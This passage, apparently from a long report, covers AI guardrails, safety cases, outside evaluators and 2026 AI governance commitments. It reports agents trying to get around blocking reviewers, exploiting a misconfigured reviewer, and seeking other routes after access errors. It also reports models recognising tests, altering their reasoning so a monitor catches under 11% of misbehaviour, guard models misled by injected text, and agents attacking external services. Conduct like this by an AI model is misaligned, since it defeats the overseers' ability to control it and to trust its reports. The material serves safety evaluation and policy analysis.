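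Testers who could adapt their attacks kept getting past published defences in 2025 and 2026, though it took them longer. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation bypassed ChatGPT Agent's protections about half the time. The testers first thought the flaws they had found were useless to an attacker, so a shorter test would have been reassuring.

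AISI's review of two years of testing, published in December 2025, found that every system AISI had tested remained vulnerable to some kind of bypass. The time AISI's testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules grew from minutes to several hours between model generations, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that works against the best-defended systems.

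Guard models that judge agents may be easier to mislead. In Ray's tests, inserting one short passage, chosen in advance, misled 8 of 11 guard models and raised their miss rates by 20 to 60 percentage points. An attacker who could try other passages would do at least as well.

Most of these results concern models that judge text. The daily cap depends on a sum, which clever wording can't change, so an adaptive test of it should concentrate on the clock, the ledger and any other way to move money.

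### Running the agent with the gate on

OpenAI tested how its models react when Auto-review, a second model that checks some of Codex's commands, blocks an action. Each run began just after a block. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying nearly the same command. In 0.3% of runs, it exploited gaps in a reviewer that OpenAI had deliberately misconfigured. Astra never tried to get around the block, though OpenAI cautions that finding no failures in such tests doesn't show that the model will obey every restriction elsewhere.

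That caution is justified, because both models behaved worse when the barrier was part of the workplace software, such as an "access denied" error. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to do the task in 64% of those runs, and Astra did so in 19%. A guardrail's results with one model are therefore a poor guide to its results with another model, or to what happens when the refusal comes from a different source.

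AISI's July incident shows what can happen when testers don't repeat this work. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

Fixed attacks also need replacing from time to time. OpenAI has retired two of its prompt injection tests because recent models resist nearly all the attacks in them. A developer can still run old tests after each small change to catch a defence that has stopped working, and save the more resource-intensive adaptive test for a new model or tool.

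### Models that recognise a test

A test is informative only if the agent behaves in it much as it would in use. An agent that recognises a test may follow the rules more carefully because it expects someone to check, or take more risks because nothing in a simulation is real. The test can therefore overstate or understate how well the guardrail holds. AISI considers this the main limitation of its September result, and it cannot say when the agents in the July runs believed they were in a test.

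The problem seems to be growing. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's commentary on OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, says the card reports more signs of such recognition in that model than in the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

Testers look for these signs mainly in a model's written reasoning, which newer models can control better. When told to modify its reasoning, Astra did so in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, for reasoning of similar length. Forkast reports that when OpenAI told Astra to evade oversight, a monitor that read only its reasoning caught less than 11% of its misbehavior, compared with nearly all of the previous model's. Astra was following instructions in these tests, so they don't show that it hides its reasoning in ordinary work. But they do mean that testers can't assume a model failed to notice a test just because its reasoning doesn't mention one.

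Test environments also contain clues about who is running them. In April 2026, AISI described an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in one of its sandboxes. Although AISI had taken countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real work, as OpenAI did with its staff's coding tasks. They can also keep counting violations in real use after release.

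A gate's miss rate is easier to protect from this problem than the agent's rate of rule-breaking, because a tester can send forbidden tool calls straight to the gate. A program that enforces a payment cap gives the same answer whatever the agent believes about its situation. The tester still has to guess which calls a real agent would make and, if the gate is a guard model that reads the surrounding conversation, has to supply a realistic conversation too.

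### What a published result should contain

Ray proposes that anyone reporting how well a guardrail works should include at least four items. The table compares these items with the figures Anthropic published in March 2026 for Claude Code's automatic check. Details of the check's rules come from a summary by gu-log (2026).

| Ray's minimum | What Anthropic published | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| The policy language, the facts the gate can look up and the information it trusts | More than 20 default rules on what to block, a list of exceptions, which systems count as internal, and what the guard model reads | Mostly |
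| The target miss rate and false-block rate, not just a general score such as AUC | A measured miss rate of 17% on real overstepping and 5.7% on synthetic data theft, with 0.4% false blocks | Mostly, though these are results, not targets |
| Whether the agent learns that the gate has blocked it, with paired runs to show how its behavior changes | The agent receives the reason for each block, but the error rates come from collected examples, not paired runs | Half |
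| The cases used for calibration, why future cases should resemble them, and the allowance for attackers behind any guarantee | The source of each set of cases, with no guarantee and no allowance for attackers | Partly |

Anthropic published more than many developers do. The fourth item matters less for a product with no guarantee. The missing paired runs are a more serious gap, because Anthropic relies on the agent to recover from a false block by retrying. Paired runs would show how often retrying succeeds, fails or leads to something worse.

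The fourth item still matters to anyone applying the figures to their own work. The outside test that BestHub describes deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets next to each other. In that test, the guard model missed most of the dangerous actions it checked and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Anthropic's 0.4% came from its own staff's everyday tool calls, so a company whose agents often work close to a forbidden target would have to measure both rates again.

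## Arguing that a system is safe enough, and having outsiders check

Before the email assistant goes into use, someone has to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, based on the limits on its access and the user's approvals as well as the test results, which are not enough on their own. This explanation is called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used such arguments long before AI developers did.

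A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this assistant will not lose more than $1,500". Evidence supports the claim, and an argument explains why the evidence is enough. The case should also list its defeaters, which are doubts that would undermine the claim if true.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer can make for a system's safety into four kinds: the system cannot cause a catastrophe, controls would prevent it from causing one, it could cause one but is trustworthy, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. Guardrails mostly support the argument from control. Access limits can support the argument from inability, which is usually easier to check.

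### A safety case for the email assistant

Suppose the developer claims that the assistant will lose at most $1,500 of the user's money in any month, and that the chance that it will email personal data to anyone not on the approved list is below 1%. These figures are invented.

| Part of the case | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant can spend at most $1,500 a month | The bank allows no overdraft, and the user refills the account by hand once a month | The assistant can reach another account |
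| It proposes about two forbidden emails a month | Test runs without the guardrail | It behaves differently in real use |
| The guard model misses at most 1% of them | It caught all 300 in a test | Real disclosures are harder to recognise |
| The user, who approves every email to an unlisted recipient, refuses three-quarters of those the guard model misses | The user refused 30 of 40 planted requests | The user has stopped reading the requests |

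The argument about emails starts with two forbidden emails a month. Of these, 1% get past the guard model, and a quarter of those get past the user, so the expected number of disclosures is 2 × 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.005 a month. The chance of at least one disclosure in a month is therefore at most 0.5%, which is within the claim.

Some assumptions, if false, would only weaken the case. If the emails that fool the guard model always fool the user too, the approval step adds no protection and the bound rises to 2%. The claim about emails then fails, but the limit on losses still holds.

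The whole case depends on the assumption that the assistant can send emails and move money only through the two tools the gate checks, which the table does not list. If someone later added a web browser so that the assistant could look up opening hours, the assistant could use it with the user's mailbox to reset the password to the user's savings account and log in. The $1,500 limit would no longer apply, and neither the guard model nor the user would check what the assistant did there. The case would then fail even if all the evidence in the table were still accurate. A reviewer should therefore look for assumptions that several parts of a case share, and the developer should reopen the case whenever the assistant gets a new tool.

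The evidence itself is also harder to trust when agents are more capable. Anthropic has sketched safety cases for a hypothetical model that could, for all its developers know, deliberately underperform in tests or undermine monitoring. Such a model might propose two forbidden emails a month in testing and many more afterwards.

### Scores that cannot offset a failure

A weighted average is a poor way to summarise the evidence for a safety case if one false assumption can invalidate the whole case. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem when scoring the actions that language models recommend to operators of industrial plants. A recommendation gets an overall score only if it passes all five gates. The record must be complete, the evidence must be valid, the model must have understood the hazard, it must have the authority to propose the action, and no simulation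 or rule may predict unacceptable physical consequences.

Recommendations that pass get a weighted score, with 15% for evidence, 15% for understanding the hazard, 20% for authority and procedure, 30% for physical consequences and 20% for usefulness. Suppose one recommendation is perfect except that the model had no authority to make it, while another earns 70% on everything. An ordinary average would rank the unauthorised one higher, by 80% to 70%, but ADMITBench excludes it from the ranking. When the model lacks authority or good evidence, holding off or passing the decision to a person counts as a valid action.

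Because the ranking leaves out failures, a model that failed the gates in 90 cases out of 100 could still have an excellent average on the other ten. Misra and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the number of failures at each gate. They have built profiles of only two kinds of plant, a chemical reactor and a distillation column, and they warn that passing is not a safety certificate. The gates also depend on the engineering judgments in each profile being sound.

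### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 29 September 2026, two months after its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The paper covers only reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the results. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes OpenAI calling safety cases an "aspirational north star", so the paper's guidelines are only a step towards a safety case.

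They ask for evidence on three subjects:

- **Alignment**, or whether the model acts as its developers intend. AI agents and people review the training tasks, and graders penalise cheating. Graders do not see the model's written reasoning, because rewarding it could teach the model to hide its intentions. Developers also run stress tests and track how often the model recognises a test.
- **Containment**. Developers use versions of the model saved during training to attack the sandbox and every service the model could reach.
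- **Monitoring**. A live monitor alerts a person on call and automatically pauses the run, and the developer keeps transcripts in storage that nobody can rewrite.

The approvals would come from inside the company. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi lists the research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist as approvers, and would add the board and members of the technical staff. He also wants an attempted violation to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. That would make the record more useful, since blocked attempts show how much the safety case depends on the safeguard. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI says a model now needs a safety review before it advances to the next stage, and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee the decisions.

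Under the proposal, thresholds would block a run if the model recognises too many tests, but neither The Indian Express nor thezvi reports a value for them, or a maximum rate of misbehavior. OpenAI has set numerical targets for how fast it responds. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. Staff should then pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI says a central control can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of their order. These targets limit how long a detected failure lasts, but not how often failures happen or how many go undetected.

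On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that companies prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to cross a capability threshold. It would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity does not measure how well a safeguard works, and outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code.

### Failure rates in industrial safety

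David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's model launches before he resigned, argues that advanced AI needs safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation, according to CNA's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*. Such industries often set a maximum failure rate. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level has one band of failure rates for functions that have to act at most once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, and another for functions in frequent or constant use. The last column uses the rule of three from the discussion of testing to show how many hours without a failure would demonstrate the least strict rate in each band.

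| Level | Chance of failure when needed (rare use) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent use) | Failure-free hours required |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300 million |

Anthropic reported a miss rate of 17% for Claude Code's automatic check, just outside the weakest band for rare use, and later a rate of 7%, just inside it. But a gate on an agent works constantly, so the far stricter hourly bands are the relevant ones.

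A popular product could accumulate enough hours quickly, since a million copies of an agent could complete 300 million hours in under two weeks. But copies of one model share its weaknesses, so their hours are not independent trials. An hour with an undetected failure also counts as an hour without failure, and some of the breaches of 2026 went unnoticed for months. The count has to restart with each new model, which now arrives every month or two.

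For software, IEC 61508 prescribes methods of specifying, writing and reviewing the program rather than counting hours, because software faults come from design mistakes. The methods are stricter at higher levels. They suit a payment cap, which is a short program with one job, but not a language model, because nobody wrote its behavior line by line and nobody can list in advance every dangerous thing a general-purpose agent might do. A developer could therefore plausibly earn an industrial rating for particular controls around an agent, but there is currently no credible way to earn one for the agent itself.

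### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a research programme that aims to replace hours of testing with a proof. The programme requires three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in that world model or, failing that, produces an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't.

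If it worked, this approach would have large advantages over testing. A proof covers situations that no tester thought of, including those an attacker would choose. Nobody has to trust the AI system that found the proof, because a small, simple program can check it, however clever that system is. The approach would also yield the kind of number that industrial standards require, without 300 million hours of testing. The payment cap already works this way on a small scale. Its world model is a ledger in which each payment adds to the day's total, and its specification is that the total stays at or below $1,000. A verifier can prove that the gate never allows a payment that would exceed that limit.

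The main objection is that nobody has an adequate model of the world in which a general-purpose agent acts. To bound the chance that an email discloses an illness, the model would have to predict what its readers already know and could infer. A proof also applies only to the modelled world. If ε is the proven bound and μ is the probability that the model is wrong in some way that matters, then

*P*(harm) ≤ ε + μ.

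If ε is one in a million and μ is 1%, the bound is about 1%, and a better proof would hardly change it. The value of μ can't come from a proof. For example, a model of OpenAI's test environment would probably have assumed that the package service worked as designed, but it didn't.

Supporters can reply that a world model doesn't have to predict everything. It can allow for any outcome that can't be ruled out, and the system can switch to a safe fallback when events depart from the model. Testing depends on a model too, since it assumes that future cases will resemble the test cases. A written model at least lets critics look for what is missing.

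This reply is persuasive for a drone or a power grid, where physics limits what can happen. For a general assistant, the same pessimism rules out useful actions. If any email might lead to a disclosure, the assistant cannot send email. Bengio and colleagues' cautious guardrail had this problem even in a very simple simulation.

### Reviewing the documents

The people who write a safety case usually want the system to go ahead, so an outsider should look for assumptions the case leaves out. The least intrusive way to do this is to review the developer's documents. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section of an Anthropic risk report on automated AI research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions in a staff survey that the section used as evidence.

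Reviewers depend on what the company gives them. That section relied substantially on unpublished evidence, only some of which METR had received through other work with Anthropic. For an earlier review, Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers and interviews with key staff. Even then, a reviewer who critiques the company's argument may never learn of a problem that the company omitted or didn't know about.

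### Tests by invited experts

Experts who test the system can find such problems. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning.

From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system from inside the company. They found several new weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitor, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers have not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and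 the researchers could not independently disclose what it removed.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. An embedded evaluator can follow a problem from one team or document to the next, which is hard for an expert with a fixed list of questions.

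Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks. Unlike those banks, Anthropic chose its own evaluator.

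OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table summarises the publication terms at both companies, where they are known.

| Evaluator | Subject | Access | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Close to that of employees | Its findings, without approval; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge publicly |
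| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Limited | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
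| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access", not defined further | Findings as the work progresses, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

METR, the fourth organisation, will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI acknowledges this is narrower than the assessment METR proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

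These terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. None of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can say publicly when OpenAI declines to confirm something. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, points out that none of the four evaluators is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

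Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October say the structure makes it easy for the company to hide things. They know the company well but are also in dispute with it. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information and denies dismissing them for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

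METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies provide access and credits for running their models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. To thezvi, Goodfire's role looks more like contract work for OpenAI. Refusing payment removes one conflict of interest, but an evaluator still needs the company's permission and may hope to be invited back. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since asked for a law requiring outside oversight by a federal agency or a licensed auditor, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*.

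## What companies and governments have promised, and what can be verified

Congress has not passed the law that Amodei asked for, so outside checks on AI companies in the US still depend heavily on promises. The table compares the main promises and laws on five points: what exactly the commitment is, whether it includes a quantity, whether it sets a threshold, who checks it, and what happens if it isn't met.

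| Commitment | Content | Quantity | Threshold | Who checks | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee | None | None | An auditor the company works with | No penalty; the committee has problems fixed |
| Anthropic's delay | Training of its next model starts in January, not November | At least six weeks | Enough progress on security and alignment | Anthropic decides | A longer delay |
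| Anthropic's waiting period | A new model does not help to build a more capable one at first | 14 days | Any model that advances the frontier | Anthropic | Not specified |
| Amodei's proposed law | Risk assessments, tests, embedded evaluators, a waiting period and rising safety standards | A wait of 60 to 90 days | Capability levels, still undefined | Government or licensed auditors | Authorities could block training or release |
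| OpenAI's proposed limits | No progress past a capability limit without adequate safeguards | None agreed | Perplexity and other tests | Not specified | Not specified |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents | 15 days to report most incidents | The company sets its own | State authorities | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | Human oversight and robustness for high-risk systems | None for errors | An "appropriate" level | The provider, and national authorities | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
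| The UK's four guardrails | Human control, openness, independent checks and public benefit | None | None | Independent experts, not named | Not specified |

No row contains a required miss rate or false-block rate. Apart from the fines, the numbers are all periods of time, which are easy to specify and measure. But a company could comply with a 14-day wait and still run a guardrail that lets through half of all dangerous actions.

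### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", better known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. The phrase "morally binding" in that headline overstates the strength of the accord, which Mascellino (2026) describes as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

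Each company commits to four layers of control. It monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and so does an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure that any problems are fixed.

One clause, which deals directly with agents, requires controls to ensure that the companies' models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The companies have promised only to put such controls in place, so a breach would not by itself show that a company had broken its promise. That would depend on whether its controls were "robust", and the Accord has no test for robustness.

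It is also unclear who is responsible for a model when someone other than its developer is running it. Three weeks after the signing, agents operated by Trajectory Labs, reportedly on a Google model, probed Epoch AI's website. Google might reasonably say that its own controls were not at fault, and Trajectory Labs had not signed anything.

The outside auditor is potentially the strongest part of the Accord, but the signatories have not agreed on a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. One company's auditor might spend a month attacking its guardrails while another's spends a week reading the documentation, and both companies could report that they had passed. None of the four layers requires a company to publish its auditor's findings.

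Opinions of the Accord differ mainly on whether self-regulation is a good place to start. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the Accord a positive step in many ways but says it leaves questions about governing advanced AI unanswered. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

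Shareholders and journalists can check some of the Accord's promises by asking each company to name its auditor and the directors on its committee. A company that can't name them has not kept its promise. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and an auditor's report would mean much more if they agreed on one set of tests. They acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law.

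### Anthropic's delay

In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow down so that work on preventing risks can keep up. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed principles for legislation and described what Anthropic would do without waiting for a law.

The most prominent step is Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic wants the time to improve alignment and to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. No security incident prompted the decision, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, and Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Smaller research projects are continuing, as Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期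 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a personal newsletter post, objects that outsiders cannot verify any of this. They never saw the original schedule and will not see when training starts, and Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough.

The objection is right about the standard but too strong about the dates. As the newsletter itself notes, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the document it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, and a false statement in that document carries legal risk. METR's embedded evaluators at Anthropic might also be able to find out when training starts and report it. But they can't compare Anthropic's progress in January with a target it set in November unless it gave them that target.

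It is also hard to say how far the delay sets Anthropic back. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR recently estimated that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a complete stop of six weeks would give up as much progress as a twelve-week stop would have a year ago. But Anthropic is continuing its research and still releasing models it has already trained, so this is not a complete stop. Tech Trenches points out that two of those models came out on 9 November.

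Anthropic also says it has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Mynavi News reports that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than 100 others to follow, and now requires its most sensitive models to run on computing clusters with tightly restricted access. These figures measure effort, but they don't show how secure the systems are, which depends on how many flaws remain and how serious they are. The access restrictions are easier to check, because an evaluator can try to reach the clusters from an ordinary employee's account.

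### A wait between one model and the next

After it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research aimed at making later models more capable. Amodei presents this as an experiment and a first step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. The wait gives human researchers time to study a new model before it influences the next one.

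Safety and security research is exempt, which makes sense because a better model may also be better at finding flaws in a sandbox. But Anthropic decides which projects count, and some serve both safety and capabilities. For example, if a new model spent its first week removing misleading examples from the next model's training data, the next model might be more honest and would probably be more capable too. An evaluator reading the project's records would have to judge which aim was the main one.

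Amodei wants the law to require a wait of about 60 to 90 days for any model that is substantially more capable than earlier ones. Anthropic's own wait is between a sixth and a quarter as long. The gap is understandable, because a company that waits alone falls behind its competitors, while a law would make them all wait.

The longer period could change how companies work, because a 60-day wait might not be over when the next model is ready. Anthropic's releases of 22 September and 9 November, for example, were 48 days apart. The wait would apply to either release only if it counted as a substantial improvement, which the law would have to define. Without a definition, a company could avoid the wait by making many small improvements instead of one large one.

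### What Amodei wants the law to require

The rest of Amodei's proposal is more specific about enforcement than any of the voluntary promises:

- Companies would have to assess risks when they start training a new frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as before they release it. They would also have to disclose serious incidents caused by their models.
- A government agency, or auditors it licenses, would test models and could block their training, internal use or release if the risk to society was unacceptable.
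- Companies would have to admit independent evaluators with access close to that of employees.
- Authorities could stop a model that reached a certain level of capability without meeting the safety and security standards for that level.

Rules that apply only to public release would not cover much of what went wrong in 2026, since the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test. The proposal also includes at least one test with a clear result. Deutscher reports that auditors would use simulated cyberattacks to test how well a company protects its model weights. The company fails if the auditors can steal the weights; otherwise, it has at least withstood an attack of known length by people of known skill.

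Under Amodei's plan, federal law would set a minimum and states could go further in many areas. A company that followed the rules could still be liable for harm caused by its lack of care. Rules written in advance will miss some dangers, and a company would have less reason to look for those dangers if following the rules protected it from liability.

Amodei's proposal leaves out the hardest part, as one would expect in an early outline. It does not define the capability levels or the safety standards that go with them, so we cannot tell which of today's models an authority would have stopped. The blogger thezvi raises a more basic doubt in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He reads Amodei as assuming that careful operation and moderate caution can make the risks acceptably small, and he considers even the best practice that Anthropic hopes others will copy "woefully inadequate".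 If he is right, a company could meet every requirement in the proposal and still build an AI system that nobody can control.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI published a proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. It calls for proof of adequate safeguards at each capability threshold and for limits on how far AI systems exceed human intelligence. The limits, which can rise over time, reflect a worry that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if they could no longer understand it.

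OpenAI has not proposed how anyone would enforce the limits or what governments would do. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the plan "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The plan is more a request for an agreement than a promise, and OpenAI's reason for wanting an agreement is persuasive. The company says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors follow comparable standards, so a cautious company may lose ground to a careless one. It had made a similar case in September in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which called for common measurements and common procedures for reporting incidents.

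OpenAI also says it accepted a "real competitive cost" when it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. Deutscher describes this as a step similar to Anthropic's, taken with OpenAI's next flagship model, but OpenAI's post refers to the September pause and announces no new delay. The two steps also had different causes, since OpenAI's followed a series of security incidents.

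### Why a perplexity limit is hard to compare

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who expects "further transformative capabilities" when models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. He wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until their monitoring of AI behavior meets a concrete milestone.

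In a perplexity test, the model reads a passage as a series of *N* tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N) / *N*.

A lower value means better prediction. With natural logarithms, a value of 0.7 corresponds to a perplexity of *e*^0.7, or about 2. On average, the model's uncertainty is then equivalent to a choice between two equally likely tokens.

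Dividing by *N* causes a problem, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its models' perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so the sum in the formula comes to 910 for both. One divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,690:

| | Sum for the passage | Tokens | Log-perplexity |
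|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 910 | 1,300 | 0.70 |
| Second model | 910 | 1,690 | 0.54 |

The first model has just reached Pachocki's range and the second is far past it, but neither is better. Even 3% more tokens would move a model across the whole range, from 0.70 to 0.68.

Regulators could solve this problem by dividing the sum by the number of characters in the passage, which is the same for every model. They would also need a shared set of passages and a way to keep companies from training on them, because a model is unusually good at predicting text it was trained on.

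Other problems are harder to solve. Pachocki himself accepts that the figures are difficult to compare between companies, and that perplexity does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay within the limit while its agents got much better at breaking into computers. Because high perplexity would let a company continue, it would also have a reason to make its model look worse at prediction than it is.

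Perplexity may still be useful because it can be measured for any large language model, whatever tasks the model was built for. Ordinary benchmarks become less useful as models learn to solve them. Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, so perplexity could warn of abilities that nobody has thought to test for. That makes it a plausible trigger for closer inspection, but a weak basis on its own for stopping a company.

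The second half of the proposal is more relevant to guardrails. OpenAI wants the conditions for passing the first threshold to focus on whether people can monitor the model, because it has found that more capable models are harder to monitor. Such a condition could, for example, require developers to show that a monitor catches 95% of deliberate misbehavior, with a stated limit on false alarms. The monitor that caught less than 11% of Astra's misbehavior when it read only the model's reasoning would have failed that test.

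### Company frameworks and the laws behind them

Before these proposals, the main promises were in the companies' own safety frameworks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development as well. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has similar thresholds, called critical capability levels. Both frameworks describe their thresholds in words, and the company itself decides whether a model has crossed one.

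A company can also rewrite its framework. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, but version 3.0 changed that commitment. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. A company that adopts such a clause is being honest about competitive pressure, but its promise then depends on its least careful rival.

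California's SB 53, signed in 2025, gives these documents some legal force. The largest developers must publish a framework and follow it, and the state can fine them up to $1 million per violation if they don't. They can change the framework if they publish the new version with a justification. The state can therefore enforce a company's promises without deciding what they should be. One drawback is that a company risks a fine if it writes "we will block 99% of forbidden tool calls" but hardly does if it writes "we will take appropriate measures." New York's RAISE Act, signed the same year, takes a similar approach.

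The EU AI Act sets requirements, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used to select job applicants or run critical infrastructure. An assistant that sends email and pays one person's bills would probably not count as high-risk. The EU has postponed these requirements.

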